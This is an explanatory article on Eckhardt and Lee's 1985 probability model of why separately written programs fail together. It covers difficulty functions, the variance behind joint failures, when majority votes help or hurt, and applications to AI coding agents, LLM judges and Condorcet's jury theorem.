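# The Eckhardt and Lee model of coincident software failures, and what it implies for checking by diverse programs, AI models and proofs

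## Why separately built programs were expected to fail separately

The Eckhardt and Lee model uses probability theory to explain why programs written to do the same job by separate teams, with no contact between them, will still tend to fail on the same inputs. This happens because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the model in 1985 as *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a technical memorandum of NASA's Langley Research Center. By then, engineers were putting pairs of separately written programs into aircraft and railway signalling, and some calculated the safety of a pair by multiplying the two programs' small failure probabilities together, a habit that came from hardware.

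### Why a copy does not help

Pumps and circuit boards wear out, so where a pump is essential, an engineer fits two, and the second takes over when the first breaks. The two wear out at different times and for largely unrelated reasons, so they are rarely both broken at once. According to Eckhardt and Lee, hardware designers assumed that their components shared no design faults and that separate processes of decay caused most failures. On that assumption, designers could multiply the components' failure probabilities to estimate the chance that all of them would fail together.

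A program fails because of a mistake that has been in it since somebody wrote or last changed it, not because it has decayed. The mistake may come from the specification (the document that states what the program should do), the code, or the tools that turned the code into something a machine can run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call all of these design faults. A second copy of the program contains the same faults, so both copies fail if they receive an input that triggers one.

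On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other stood by. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the active unit's software failed to convert a number called the horizontal bias from one format to another, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The standby unit was running the same code on the same flight, and it shut down too. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown rule to a habit in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures", for which switching to a backup is a sensible response.

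A single flight plan caused a similar failure in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs the service, found that the plan contained two different waypoints with the same name. The primary flight-plan system could not process it and went into a fail-safe mode, and so did the backup. Staff had to enter plans by hand, and automatic processing resumed only after six hours.

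Identical copies of a program can protect against some design faults. Some software fails only in a particular temporary state, and two copies running slightly out of step may not be in that state at the same time. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, in which such pairs survived 82% of the failures that software caused. This protection comes from small differences in what each copy is doing, so it disappears when the fault lies in how the program treats the input itself.

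### Several programs and a vote

In 1977 and 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which N teams who do not talk to one another each write a complete program to the same specification. All N programs, or versions, run on every input, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes this as a software analogue of the hardware practice of running N modules side by side. The idea is older than electronic computers. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Charles Babbage was probably the first person to recommend using two computers, by which he meant people who did sums.

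Proponents of the approach hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that if the teams worked independently, the faults left in their versions would seldom cause similar errors at the same point in two or more of them.

Both working systems and proposals relied on this assumption. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) surveyed them before reporting a test in which versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs on different microprocessors, and disconnected the system if their outputs diverged too far. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Other engineers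 saw a way to save money. Each version could be less reliable than a lone program would have to be, since voting would compensate. Testers could run huge numbers of cases without working out the right answers by hand, since two programs that agreed were presumably both correct. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

### How a program can have a failure probability

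A program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time, so it either handles that case or it does not. It can still fail "one time in a thousand" because which case arrives is random.

Littlewood and colleagues explain this with the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which must shut the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. Each occasion on which the system must respond is a demand (Eckhardt and Lee call it an input). A demand is one complete input case, so for the reactor it is the whole course of temperatures, pressures and flow rates over the period in question, not a single sensor reading. Nobody knows which demand will come next, but some are more likely than others. The demand profile, written Q, gives the probability of each demand occurring in use.

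The demands that a particular program gets wrong make up its failure set, F. Its probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the next demand falls in that set:

pfd = Q(F) = the sum of Q(x) over every demand x in F

A program that fails on three demands, which occur with probabilities 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002, has a pfd of 0.001. No one can list the failure set of a real program, because anyone who knew it would have repaired the program. The purpose of the definition is to make clear what the pfd refers to.

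Failure sets can be very small. NATS reports that the British flight-plan system, which went live in September 2018, processed over 15 million plans before it received one with all six of the attributes needed to stop it. A program's pfd also depends on where the program is used. The reference system on Ariane 5 used practically the same software as the one on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which produced inputs in the software's unchanged failure set.

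Two ways of combining versions matter most. A 1-out-of-2 system works if either of its two versions works, so it fails only when both fail on the same demand. A real example is a reactor with two separate protection channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown. A system that takes a majority vote among an odd number N of versions fails when more than half of them fail.

### One in a thousand, multiplied by itself

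Take two versions, A and B, each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Their failures are statistically independent if the chance that both occur equals the product of the separate chances:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If A and B fail independently, B still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a demand where A has failed. The 1-out-of-2 system then fails once in a million demands. A majority vote among three such versions fails when at least two of them fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 in a million for p = 0.001.

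Assuming that versions fail independently is attractive to whoever has to approve the system, because it would greatly reduce the testing needed. A program whose true probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n randomly chosen demands without failure. To be 99% confident that a pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000, an assessor therefore needs about 4,600 consecutive demands without failure, and for 1 in 10,000 about 46,000. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers completed a test of the larger size on the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in England. A pfd of 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million demands. Two versions tested on 4,600 demands each would seem to reach that figure with only 9,200 in total, provided that their pfds can legitimately be multiplied.

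How often the pair fails depends on how much the two failure sets overlap, because the pair fails exactly when a demand falls in both. If the sets share no demands, the pair never fails. If they are identical, the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, as often as either version alone, so the second version adds no protection. Independence is one point between these extremes, where the overlap has one thousandth of the probability of either set. There is no obvious reason why two programs should have exactly that overlap just because different people wrote them separately.

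Statisticians have a measure for the distance from it. The mean of a varying quantity is its average, with each value weighted by its probability. Its variance is the average squared distance from that mean, so a quantity that never varies has a variance of zero. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their own means, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Score a version 1 when it fails and 0 when it works, and its mean score is its pfd. The covariance of two versions' scores is then exactly what the multiplication leaves out:

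P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

Suppose both programs in the pair above fail together once in 10,000 demands. The covariance is then 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099. This is a small number, but an assessor who multiplied the two programs' failure probabilities has claimed a failure rate a hundred times lower than the real one.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Teams are independent if they work apart, without seeing each other's designs or discussing the problem. Failures are independent if the probability of their happening together is the product of their separate probabilities. A manager can arrange the first kind of independence but can't directly arrange the second. Early writers on N-version programming used the same word for both. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate way" in which the field uses it, and say that practitioners seem to have thought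 it reasonable to infer the second kind from the first.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes two claims. The modest claim is that separate development produces different faults and so makes joint failures less likely. The much stronger claim is that the probability of two versions failing together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Avizienis's conjecture, as worded, was of the modest kind. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that Avizienis had never put a number on "low probability", so an experiment could not test the conjecture. Statistical independence gives a definite prediction, and they argued that much of the discussion of the method implied independence and that some practitioners assumed it outright.

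Knight and Leveson doubted that separately built programs would fail independently, because people who solve a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone, for example in handling boundary cases. When they asked their programmers which parts of the task had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed about as clean a separation between teams as advocates could ask for. In their model, the versions are a random sample from all the programs that programmers might have written, so the choice of one has no influence on the choice of another. They still warned that this independence concerns only how the versions are selected, and does not imply that the versions fail independently.

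### Cheap versions and cheap checks

For decades, cost confined diverse programming to a few safety-critical industries, since N versions cost roughly N times as much to write as one. Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements.

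Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and current ones can write and review code. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post, notes that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification now that language models make each version cheap to produce. Ron and colleagues gave the specification from Knight and Leveson's experiment to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs by themselves, and collected 69 candidate programs in three programming languages.

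Code has become easier to check as well as to write. A developer can ask several language models to look for faults in the same piece of code. The developer can also run a deterministic analyser, which applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict on the same code every time. Another option is a formal proof, a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification, which a computer can check step by step. If two of these checks each miss one fault in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. Engineers made the same calculation, with the same assumption, for pairs of programs, but they counted demands on which the programs failed rather than faults that the checks missed.

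## How varying difficulty makes independent programs fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two separately written programs is correct, on average, only if every demand is equally hard to get right. Eckhardt and Lee proved this by treating both the programs the teams write and the demand that arrives as random.

### Choosing a program at random

Before a team starts work, nobody knows which program it will write. Another team with the same specification would write a different program with different faults, and so might the same team in another year. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treated writing a program as a random draw from a population of programs. The population can be real, such as the programs of everyone who could take on the job, or imaginary, such as the results of repeating the same project many times. Some programs are more likely to be drawn than others, and a program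 that does not address the problem has no chance of being drawn. Littlewood and colleagues call this idea unusual and accept that nobody could describe the whole population or know its probabilities, but the argument does not require those details.

Take one demand, x, and imagine running every program in the population on it. Each program either fails, and scores 1, or works, and scores 0. The average score, with likelier programs counting for more, is the difficulty of x:

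θ(x) = the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on demand x

Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty function. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an aircraft flown by computer. Landing in severe wind shear, where the wind changes sharply over a short distance, is a harder problem for the software's designers than straight and level flight in perfect conditions, so more of the programs they might write would get it wrong. Difficulty depends only on these failures, so a demand that looks hard but that every program handles correctly has a difficulty of zero.

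The uncertainty in the model is about which program the team has written. As Littlewood points out, a program either always fails on x or never does, whereas a pump may start today and fail to start tomorrow in the same conditions. If θ(x) is 0.3, then 30% of the programs that teams might write always fail on x and the rest never do.

The model makes two assumptions. First, each team's program is drawn independently and at random from the same population of versions, so knowing every fault in one team's program would not change the odds for the other's. Second, demands arrive one after another, each drawn independently from the same demand profile, Q.

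### From one demand to all of them

Suppose that teams A and B have each written a version, and that demand x arrives. Each version fails with probability θ(x). Because the teams' draws are independent, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

For a known demand, then, multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities is correct, because learning that A has failed doesn't change the probability that B fails. This is called conditional independence. If 30% of programs fail on x, B has a 30% chance of failing on it whether or not A does.

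An assessor does not know which demand will come next, and so has to average over all of them. Let E[ ] stand for that average, with each demand weighted by its probability in use. One randomly drawn version fails on a random demand with probability

p = E[θ] = the sum of Q(x) × θ(x) over all demands

and two versions both fail with probability

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = the sum of Q(x) × θ(x)² over all demands

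Someone who multiplies the two programs' failure probabilities has calculated (E[θ])², which means averaging the difficulties and then squaring the result. The correct calculation squares each difficulty and then averages. The gap between the two results is the variance of θ:

Var(θ) = E[(θ − p)²] = E[θ²] − 2p × E[θ] + p² = E[θ²] − p²

Moving p² to the other side gives the central formula of the model:

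P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

For the average pair, the probability of joint failure lies between p², the value that multiplication predicts, and p, the failure probability of a single version. It can't be less than p² because a variance is never negative, or more than p because θ lies between 0 and 1, so θ² never exceeds θ. The covariance of two particular programs' failures depends on how far their failure sets overlap, and its average over all the pairs that the teams might have written is exactly Var(θ).

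Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and chance picks the condition, with even odds, before each toss of the pair. Either coin by itself lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25, but the true figure is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

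Neither coin affects the other, and they share only the condition under which they are tossed, just as two versions share the demand. The extra 0.01 is the variance, since 0.4 and 0.6 each differ from the mean of 0.5 by 0.1, and 0.1² is 0.01.

Theorem 1 of the 1985 memorandum extends the calculation to a majority vote among an odd number N of versions. For each demand, one works out the probability that more than half of the versions fail, treating them as independent with probability θ(x) each, and then averages over demands:

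P(majority fails) = E[ sum over k from (N + 1)/2 to N of C(N, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways of choosing k versions out of N. For three versions this comes to E[3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³]. If the single number p replaces θ(x) throughout, the result is the formula that engineers use for hardware. Eckhardt and Lee conclude that anyone who applies the hardware formula to software has implicitly assumed that every demand is equally difficult.

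By Theorem 2, versions fail independently on a random demand if and only if θ(x) is the same for every demand, except on a set of demands with total probability zero. The condition is necessary because two versions fail independently only if Var(θ) is zero, and a quantity with zero variance takes a single value except with probability zero. If a larger group of versions fails independently, so does every pair within it, so the same condition follows. Conversely, if θ(x) always equals p, then each version fails with probability p on every demand, and the multiplication rule holds for any number of versions.

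This condition is very hard to meet. If the average program has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, then every demand must cause exactly one program in 1,000 to fail. Eckhardt and Lee note that failures are no longer independent if most inputs cause no program to fail while a few cause a small percentage of programs to fail. Most software that anyone would consider deploying probably fits that description.

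The theorem concerns averages over the population, so a single pair of programs cannot refute it. Two particular versions may never fail on the same demand, and such a pair could come even from a population in which θ is constant. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads from two coin tosses, which does not show that the coin is biased. They use the word "conditional" for probabilities that concern two particular versions already chosen, whereas later writers use it for probabilities that concern a known demand.

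### Five demands and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues invented an example small enough to check by hand. A system can receive only five different demands, and a team writes one of four possible programs. The team writes program 1 with probability 0.1, program 2 with 0.2, program 3 with 0.4 and program 4 with 0.3.

| Demand | Probability in use, Q(x) | Programs that fail on it | Difficulty, θ(x) |
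|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | none | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | 2 and 3 | 0.6 |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.7 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.3 |

For instance, the difficulty of x₃ is the probability that the team writes program 2 or program 3, which is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The demand x₁ adds nothing to either sum below because every program handles it.

- One version fails: 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058
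- Both versions fail: 0.001 × 0.1² + 0.004 × 0.6² + 0.0045 × 0.7² + 0.0005 × 0.3² = 0.0037
- Both versions fail, if failures were independent: 0.0058² = 0.0000336

A single version fails about once in 170 demands, and both versions in an average pair fail once in 270, so adding the second version removes only about a third of the failures. If the versions' failures were statistically independent, both would fail only once in about 30,000 demands.

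Summing over the possible pairs gives the same total, 0.0037, and shows which pairs contribute most to it. Programs 2 and 3 differ but fail on the same inputs, x₃ and x₄, which together have probability 0.0085. Both teams write one of these two programs with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so these pairs contribute 0.36 × 0.0085 = 0.00306 to the total. With probability 0.42, one team writes program 4 and the other writes a different program, and the two never fail together. The average of 0.0037 therefore includes pairs that give full protection as well as pairs in which the second program adds none.

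### What the first failure reveals

Dividing the probability that both versions fail by the probability that A fails gives B's chance of failing once A has failed:

P(B fails | A has failed) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

In the five-demand example, the chance that B fails given that A has failed is 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 0.64. If we don't know whether A failed, the chance that B fails is 0.0058.

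A's failure is evidence about which demand has arrived, but A has no influence on B in this calculation. Demand x₁ had a probability of 99% beforehand, but it is impossible once A has failed, because no program fails on it. The probability of x₄ is now about 54% and that of x₃ about 41%, with the remaining 4% or so shared between x₂ and x₅. B is likely to fail on these demands too. In general, A's failure multiplies each demand's probability by θ(x) / E[θ], so demands of above-average difficulty become more probable. The two programs' failures are still independent given the demand. If the assessor is told that the demand is x₄, B's chance of failing is 0.7 whether or not A has failed, because A's failure adds no information about the demand.

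Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of demand and the choice of program are exact counterparts in the model, so the same reasoning works with their roles exchanged. Suppose one program, drawn at random, receives two demands in a row. If it fails on the first, it is probably one of the weaker programs, so it is more likely to fail on the second. In the five-demand example, its chance of failing rises from 0.58% to 0.80%. For a second program given the same demand, the chance rises much more, to 64%, because the demands differ greatly in difficulty while three of the four programs are of roughly similar quality.

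Hardware failures can be dependent for the same reason, although the habit of multiplying failure probabilities came from hardware. Littlewood describes a hardware model that Hughes published in 1987, apparently without any contact with Eckhardt and Lee. The mathematics is the same, with variation in stress between operating environments replacing variation in difficulty between demands. If one of two pumps of the same type in an emergency cooling system fails to start, the environment is probably stressful for all such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too.

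### A population of mostly reliable programs

Some demands in the five-demand example cause more than half of all programs to fail, which is far worse than a competent industry would tolerate. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on real difficulties, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable to expect in practice. In it, 98.977% of demands have a difficulty of zero, so no program fails on them. Another 0.512% have a difficulty of 0.01, so one program in a hundred fails on each. The share of demands then halves with every increase of 0.01 in difficulty, reaching 0.001% at a difficulty of 0.10.

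The memorandum gives the average failure probability for this population, about 2 in 10,000, and plots the results of majority votes. It contains no figures for a pair in which one working version is enough. The following are therefore not Eckhardt and Lee's own results but new arithmetic, which applies their formula to their distribution:

| Quantity | Value | Roughly one demand in |
|---|---|---|
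| One version fails, E[θ] | 2.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,900 |
| Both versions fail, E[θ²] | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 167,000 |
| Both fail, if failures were independent, (E[θ])² | 4.15 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 million |

The two versions fail together about 145 times as often as multiplying their failure probabilities would predict. When one fails, the other also fails about 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% on an ordinary demand. The second version is still well worth having, because the pair fails about 34 times less often than one version alone, but an assessor who multiplied the probabilities would have expected the pair to fail 4,900 times less often.

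Most of the factor of 145 arises because only 1.023% of demands can make any program fail. If all of those demands were equally difficult, with θ at about 0.02, joint failures would be 1/0.01023, or about 98, times as common as under independence. The differences in difficulty among them multiply this by about 1.5. In any population of programs, if only a fraction f of demands can make any program fail, joint failures are at least 1/f times as common as under independence. An assessor who knew only that 99 demands in 100 were safe with every program would therefore know that multiplying the programs' failure probabilities underestimates joint failures by a factor of at least 100.

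### Failing together without making the same mistake

The 1985 result holds for perfectly independent teams as long as θ varies, whatever makes it vary. Writers sometimes explain the result by what programmers have in common. Ron and colleagues, summarising it in 2026, write that specifications are finite and sometimes ambiguous, and that programmers with the same training, programming language or reference books will tend to misread them in the same way. Such shared misreadings can certainly make programs fail together, but the theorem does not depend on them.

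Programmers need to share very little for their programs to fail together more often than independence would predict. Suppose, as an invented example, that each programmer gets any particular calculation wrong with probability 1%, independently of other programmers and other calculations. Half of all demands use one calculation, and the other half use twenty. A demand with one calculation has a difficulty of 0.01. A demand with twenty fails if any of them is faulty, so its difficulty is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. One version then fails on a random demand with probability 0.096. Squaring this gives a probability of 0.0092 that two versions both fail, but the true probability is 0.0166, which is 1.8 times as high. When two versions both fail on a demand with twenty calculations, about 94% of the time they have no faulty calculation in common. They fail together because such a demand gives each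 version more chances to go wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee deliberately defined "coincident errors" to include unrelated faults that the same input happens to trigger, even when the wrong outputs differ, as well as related faults that produce identical wrong outputs. The versions in the model share the problem they are meant to solve and the population they come from. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, observes that isolated teams may write programs that fail on different demands and still find the same demands difficult.

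Shared education enters the model through the difficulty function, θ(x). Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, consider organisations whose staff went to similar schools and use similar reference books. The resulting blind spots raise θ(x) for certain demands, but each team still makes its own draw from the population, so the assumption of independent development still holds. An unpredictable influence on both projects would break that assumption. An example is a correction to the specification that the manager may or may not send to the two teams halfway through. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, distinguishes hard inputs from shared influences when applying the model to AI systems that write and check code. Inputs that are hard for everyone are enough to produce joint failures, and a shared model or shared training data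 would strengthen the effect.

Shared training is not the only cause of joint failures, so a manager cannot make programs fail independently just by hiring teams with different educations. Long or intricate demands would still be harder than simple ones for every team, and multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would still not give the probability that they fail together. Different backgrounds can reduce joint failures if they make the teams struggle with different demands, which is also the aim of imposing different methods on them.

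### Rare failures can be far from independent

Whether programs fail independently depends on how much their probability of failure, θ, varies from input to input. Eckhardt and Lee state explicitly that low values of θ do not imply independence and high values do not imply dependence. Joint failures therefore need not be coincidences, even when programs hardly ever fail. Conversely, two coins that each land tails with probability 0.5 on every toss are independent, even though tails is common.

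Littlewood contrasts two extreme cases for a pair of pumps. In both cases, a single pump fails one time in ten. In the first, each pump has the same 10% chance of failing in every environment, so both fail together 1% of the time. In the second, one environment in ten stops every pump and the other nine stop none, so both fail together 10% of the time and the second pump doesn't help. An engineer who knows only the average failure probability of a single pump can't tell which case applies.

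A low average does limit the variance, which can be no larger than p(1 − p). But p² shrinks much faster than p, so even a tiny variance can be many times larger than the figure that the multiplication gives. The useful comparison is the ratio

P(both fail) / p² = 1 + Var(θ) / p²

If better training halves the difficulty of every demand in Eckhardt and Lee's population, the average failure probability halves. The true and predicted probabilities of joint failure both fall to a quarter, so the true one is still 145 times the prediction. If better tools instead make nine-tenths of the troublesome demands at each level of difficulty completely safe and leave the others as hard as before, a single version fails a tenth as often, and a pair fails together a tenth as often. But the predicted probability of joint failure, found by multiplying the two versions' average failure probabilities, falls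 to a hundredth, so the ratio rises from 145 to about 1,450.

Another distribution in the 1985 memorandum is more extreme. One demand in 100,000 causes 5% of programs to fail, and every program handles all the other demands correctly. A version from this population fails on average once in two million demands, so it is about 400 times as reliable as one from the population above. Yet by the same formula, two versions fail together 100,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one fails, the other has a one in twenty chance of failing on the same demand.

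## When more versions help, stop helping or do harm

Extra versions make a majority vote more reliable on demands that fewer than half of all programs get wrong, but less reliable on demands that more than half get wrong. A larger vote can therefore be more reliable than a single program, no more reliable than a smaller vote, or less reliable than both, depending on how difficulty varies across the demands.

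### What two more versions change

Theorem 1 of Eckhardt and Lee gives the failure probability of a majority vote as an average over demands. Let h(θ; N) stand for the quantity being averaged, which is the probability that most of an odd number N of versions fail on a demand of difficulty θ. For three versions it is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. For a single demand, the effect of adding versions looks like this:

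| Difficulty, θ | 1 version | 3 versions | 5 versions | 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.826 |

Two new versions can change the result only if the existing vote is as close as it can be. If the failing versions have a majority of one, both newcomers must work to overturn it. If the working versions have a majority of one, both newcomers must fail. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, sets out the net effect for repeated answers from one language model, where questions take the place of demands and answers the place of versions. In terms of failures, with m = (N + 1)/2, it is

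h(θ; N + 2) − h(θ; N) = C(N, m) × [θ(1 − θ)]ᵐ × (2θ − 1)

The last factor is negative when θ is below one half, so failures become rarer, and positive when θ is above one half, so they become more common. The middle factor shrinks as N grows, but most slowly for θ near one half. The chance of failure on very easy demands therefore soon stops changing much, and later changes come mostly from demands that about half of all programs get wrong. Liu also shows that an even number of versions, with a fair coin to break ties, does exactly as well as the odd number below it, so four versions are no more reliable than three.

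### When a vote is sure to help

In the table, moving from one version to three lowers the failure probability by 0.048 at θ = 0.4 and raises it by 0.048 at θ = 0.6. The gain at any distance below one half always equals the loss at the same distance above it. Eckhardt and Lee's Theorem 3 relies on this symmetry. Under the theorem, a majority vote fails no more often, on average, than a single version if every range of difficulties below one half is at least as probable in use as its mirror image above.

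In the simplest case, θ never exceeds one half, so no demand causes more than half of the programs that teams might write to fail. Voting then improves reliability on average, or at worst makes no difference. By the same symmetry, adding further pairs of versions never makes the vote less reliable on average.

A low average failure probability is not enough. If failures were independent, voting would help whenever p was below one half, which any usable program satisfies. But in Littlewood and colleagues' example with five demands, a single version fails with probability 0.0058, and two of the demands have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7. Putting the five difficulties into h gives a three-version vote a failure probability of

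0.001 × 0.028 + 0.004 × 0.648 + 0.0045 × 0.784 + 0.0005 × 0.216 = 0.0063

So three versions are slightly worse than one, even though one version handles more than 99% of demands correctly. If versions failed independently, three would have a failure probability of about 0.0001.

### The limit for a very large vote

As N grows, the proportion of versions that fail on a demand settles close to θ, by the law of large numbers. If θ is below one half, the failing versions almost never have a majority. If θ is above one half, they almost always do, and at exactly one half they have one half of the time. Averaging over demands gives the limit:

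E[h(θ; N)] → P(θ > ½) + ½ × P(θ = ½)

In the five-demand example, no demand has a difficulty of exactly one half, so the formula's second term is zero and the limit is 0.004 + 0.0045 = 0.0085. If the versions failed independently, the limit would be zero for any p below one half.

If every team follows the same mistake in the specification, θ = 1 on the demands it affects. Voting does no harm on those demands, because a single version would fail on them too, but their full probability counts towards the limit.

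### The examples of 1985

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented populations, which consists of mostly reliable programs, no demand has a difficulty above 0.10, so voting is sure to help. A vote among five versions fails roughly a hundred times less often than one version, but if the versions failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

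The number of versions needed rises quickly as difficult demands become harder and more common. If one demand in 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.05 and all others have zero, nine versions are enough to bring the vote's probability of failure below 10⁻⁹. If instead four demands in every 100,000 have a difficulty of 0.05, two have 0.10 and one has 0.15, a single version still fails only 5.5 times in a million demands, but reaching the same target takes 21 versions. The independence formula gives three versions in both cases.

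Another population includes demands with difficulties of one half or more. Voting improves on a single version here too, but the failure probability cannot fall below 5 × 10⁻⁶, however many versions vote. Five demands in a million on which more than half of all programs fail would be enough to produce that floor.

Eckhardt and Lee also found a population for which seven versions are best. With more than seven the system gets worse, though it remains better than a single version. They proved that such a decline can occur only when the population violates the condition in Theorem 3. Liu has a simple example of the same kind. Translated into demands, 70% have a difficulty of 0.1 and 30% a difficulty of 0.6:

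| Versions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the vote fails | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.248 | 0.300 |

The early gains come from the easier demands, but with five versions the vote hardly ever fails on those, so there is little left to gain. Going from five versions to seven lowers the failure probability by 0.004 on the easier demands and raises it by 0.008 on the harder ones. A designer who tested votes of one, three and five versions would see steady improvement and no sign that seven would do worse.

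Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived a formula for the best size when there are just two levels of difficulty. Let a share α of demands have difficulty θ₁, below one half, and the rest have θ₂, above it. If the vote helps at first and θ₂ is nearer to one half than θ₁ is, the best N is approximately

2 × ln[(α / (1 − α)) × (1 − 2θ₁) / (2θ₂ − 1)] / ln[θ₂(1 − θ₂) / (θ₁(1 − θ₁))]

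For Liu's example this gives 4.6, and the nearest odd number is five. Chen and colleagues also observed the rise and fall when they repeatedly asked the language model GPT-3.5 multiple-choice physics questions and took the most common answer. Newer models can show the effect too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that one of six AI judges scored 0.6 points higher on coding work with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine.

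In the most extreme of the 1985 examples, a small set of demands has a difficulty of 0.6 and every program handles all the others. Each increase in N, the number of versions voting, then makes the system more likely to fail. Its failure probability rises from 0.6 times the probability of those demands towards their full probability, an increase of two thirds. In a final variant, a small vote is better than a single version but a large one is worse, so whether voting is worthwhile depends on N.

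None of these populations came from measurements, and Eckhardt and Lee called the 0.6 case "perhaps highly unlikely". The examples prove that harm is possible but don't show how often it happens. To learn that, someone would have to find demands that most competent teams get wrong.

### Why the pair's record is not enough

The probability that two versions fail together depends only on the mean and variance of θ, but the accuracy of a vote among more versions also depends on the rest of the distribution. Measuring how often two versions fail together is therefore not enough to predict the accuracy of a larger vote. In a companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu shows that the mean and variance set upper and lower bounds on that accuracy.

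Two invented populations show how much can still vary. In population A, 0.7% of demands have a difficulty of 0.4. In population B, 1.4% have a difficulty of 0.1 and another 0.2% have a difficulty of 0.7. In both populations, all other demands have a difficulty of zero.

| Probability of failure | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.280% | 0.280% |
| Both versions in a pair | 0.112% | 0.112% |
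| Majority of 3 | 0.246% | 0.196% |
| Majority of 21 | 0.122% | 0.195% |
| Limit for a very large vote | 0 | 0.200% |

An assessor who had tested only single versions and pairs could not distinguish population A from population B, even though B is better for a vote of three versions and A is better for a vote of 21.

### Condorcet's jury

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is independently right with the same probability, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and the probability that it does so approaches one as the group grows. This is the formula for h with a single fixed θ below one half. Under these assumptions, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time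 would reach the wrong decision about once in eight billion votes.

Independence fails for juries for much the same reason as for programs. Voters who never speak to each other may still see the same misleading evidence or rely on the same faulty theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are plausibly independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once, such as the evidence. It adds that some questions will then be so misleading that most voters get them wrong, which undermines the assumption that voters are right more often than not.

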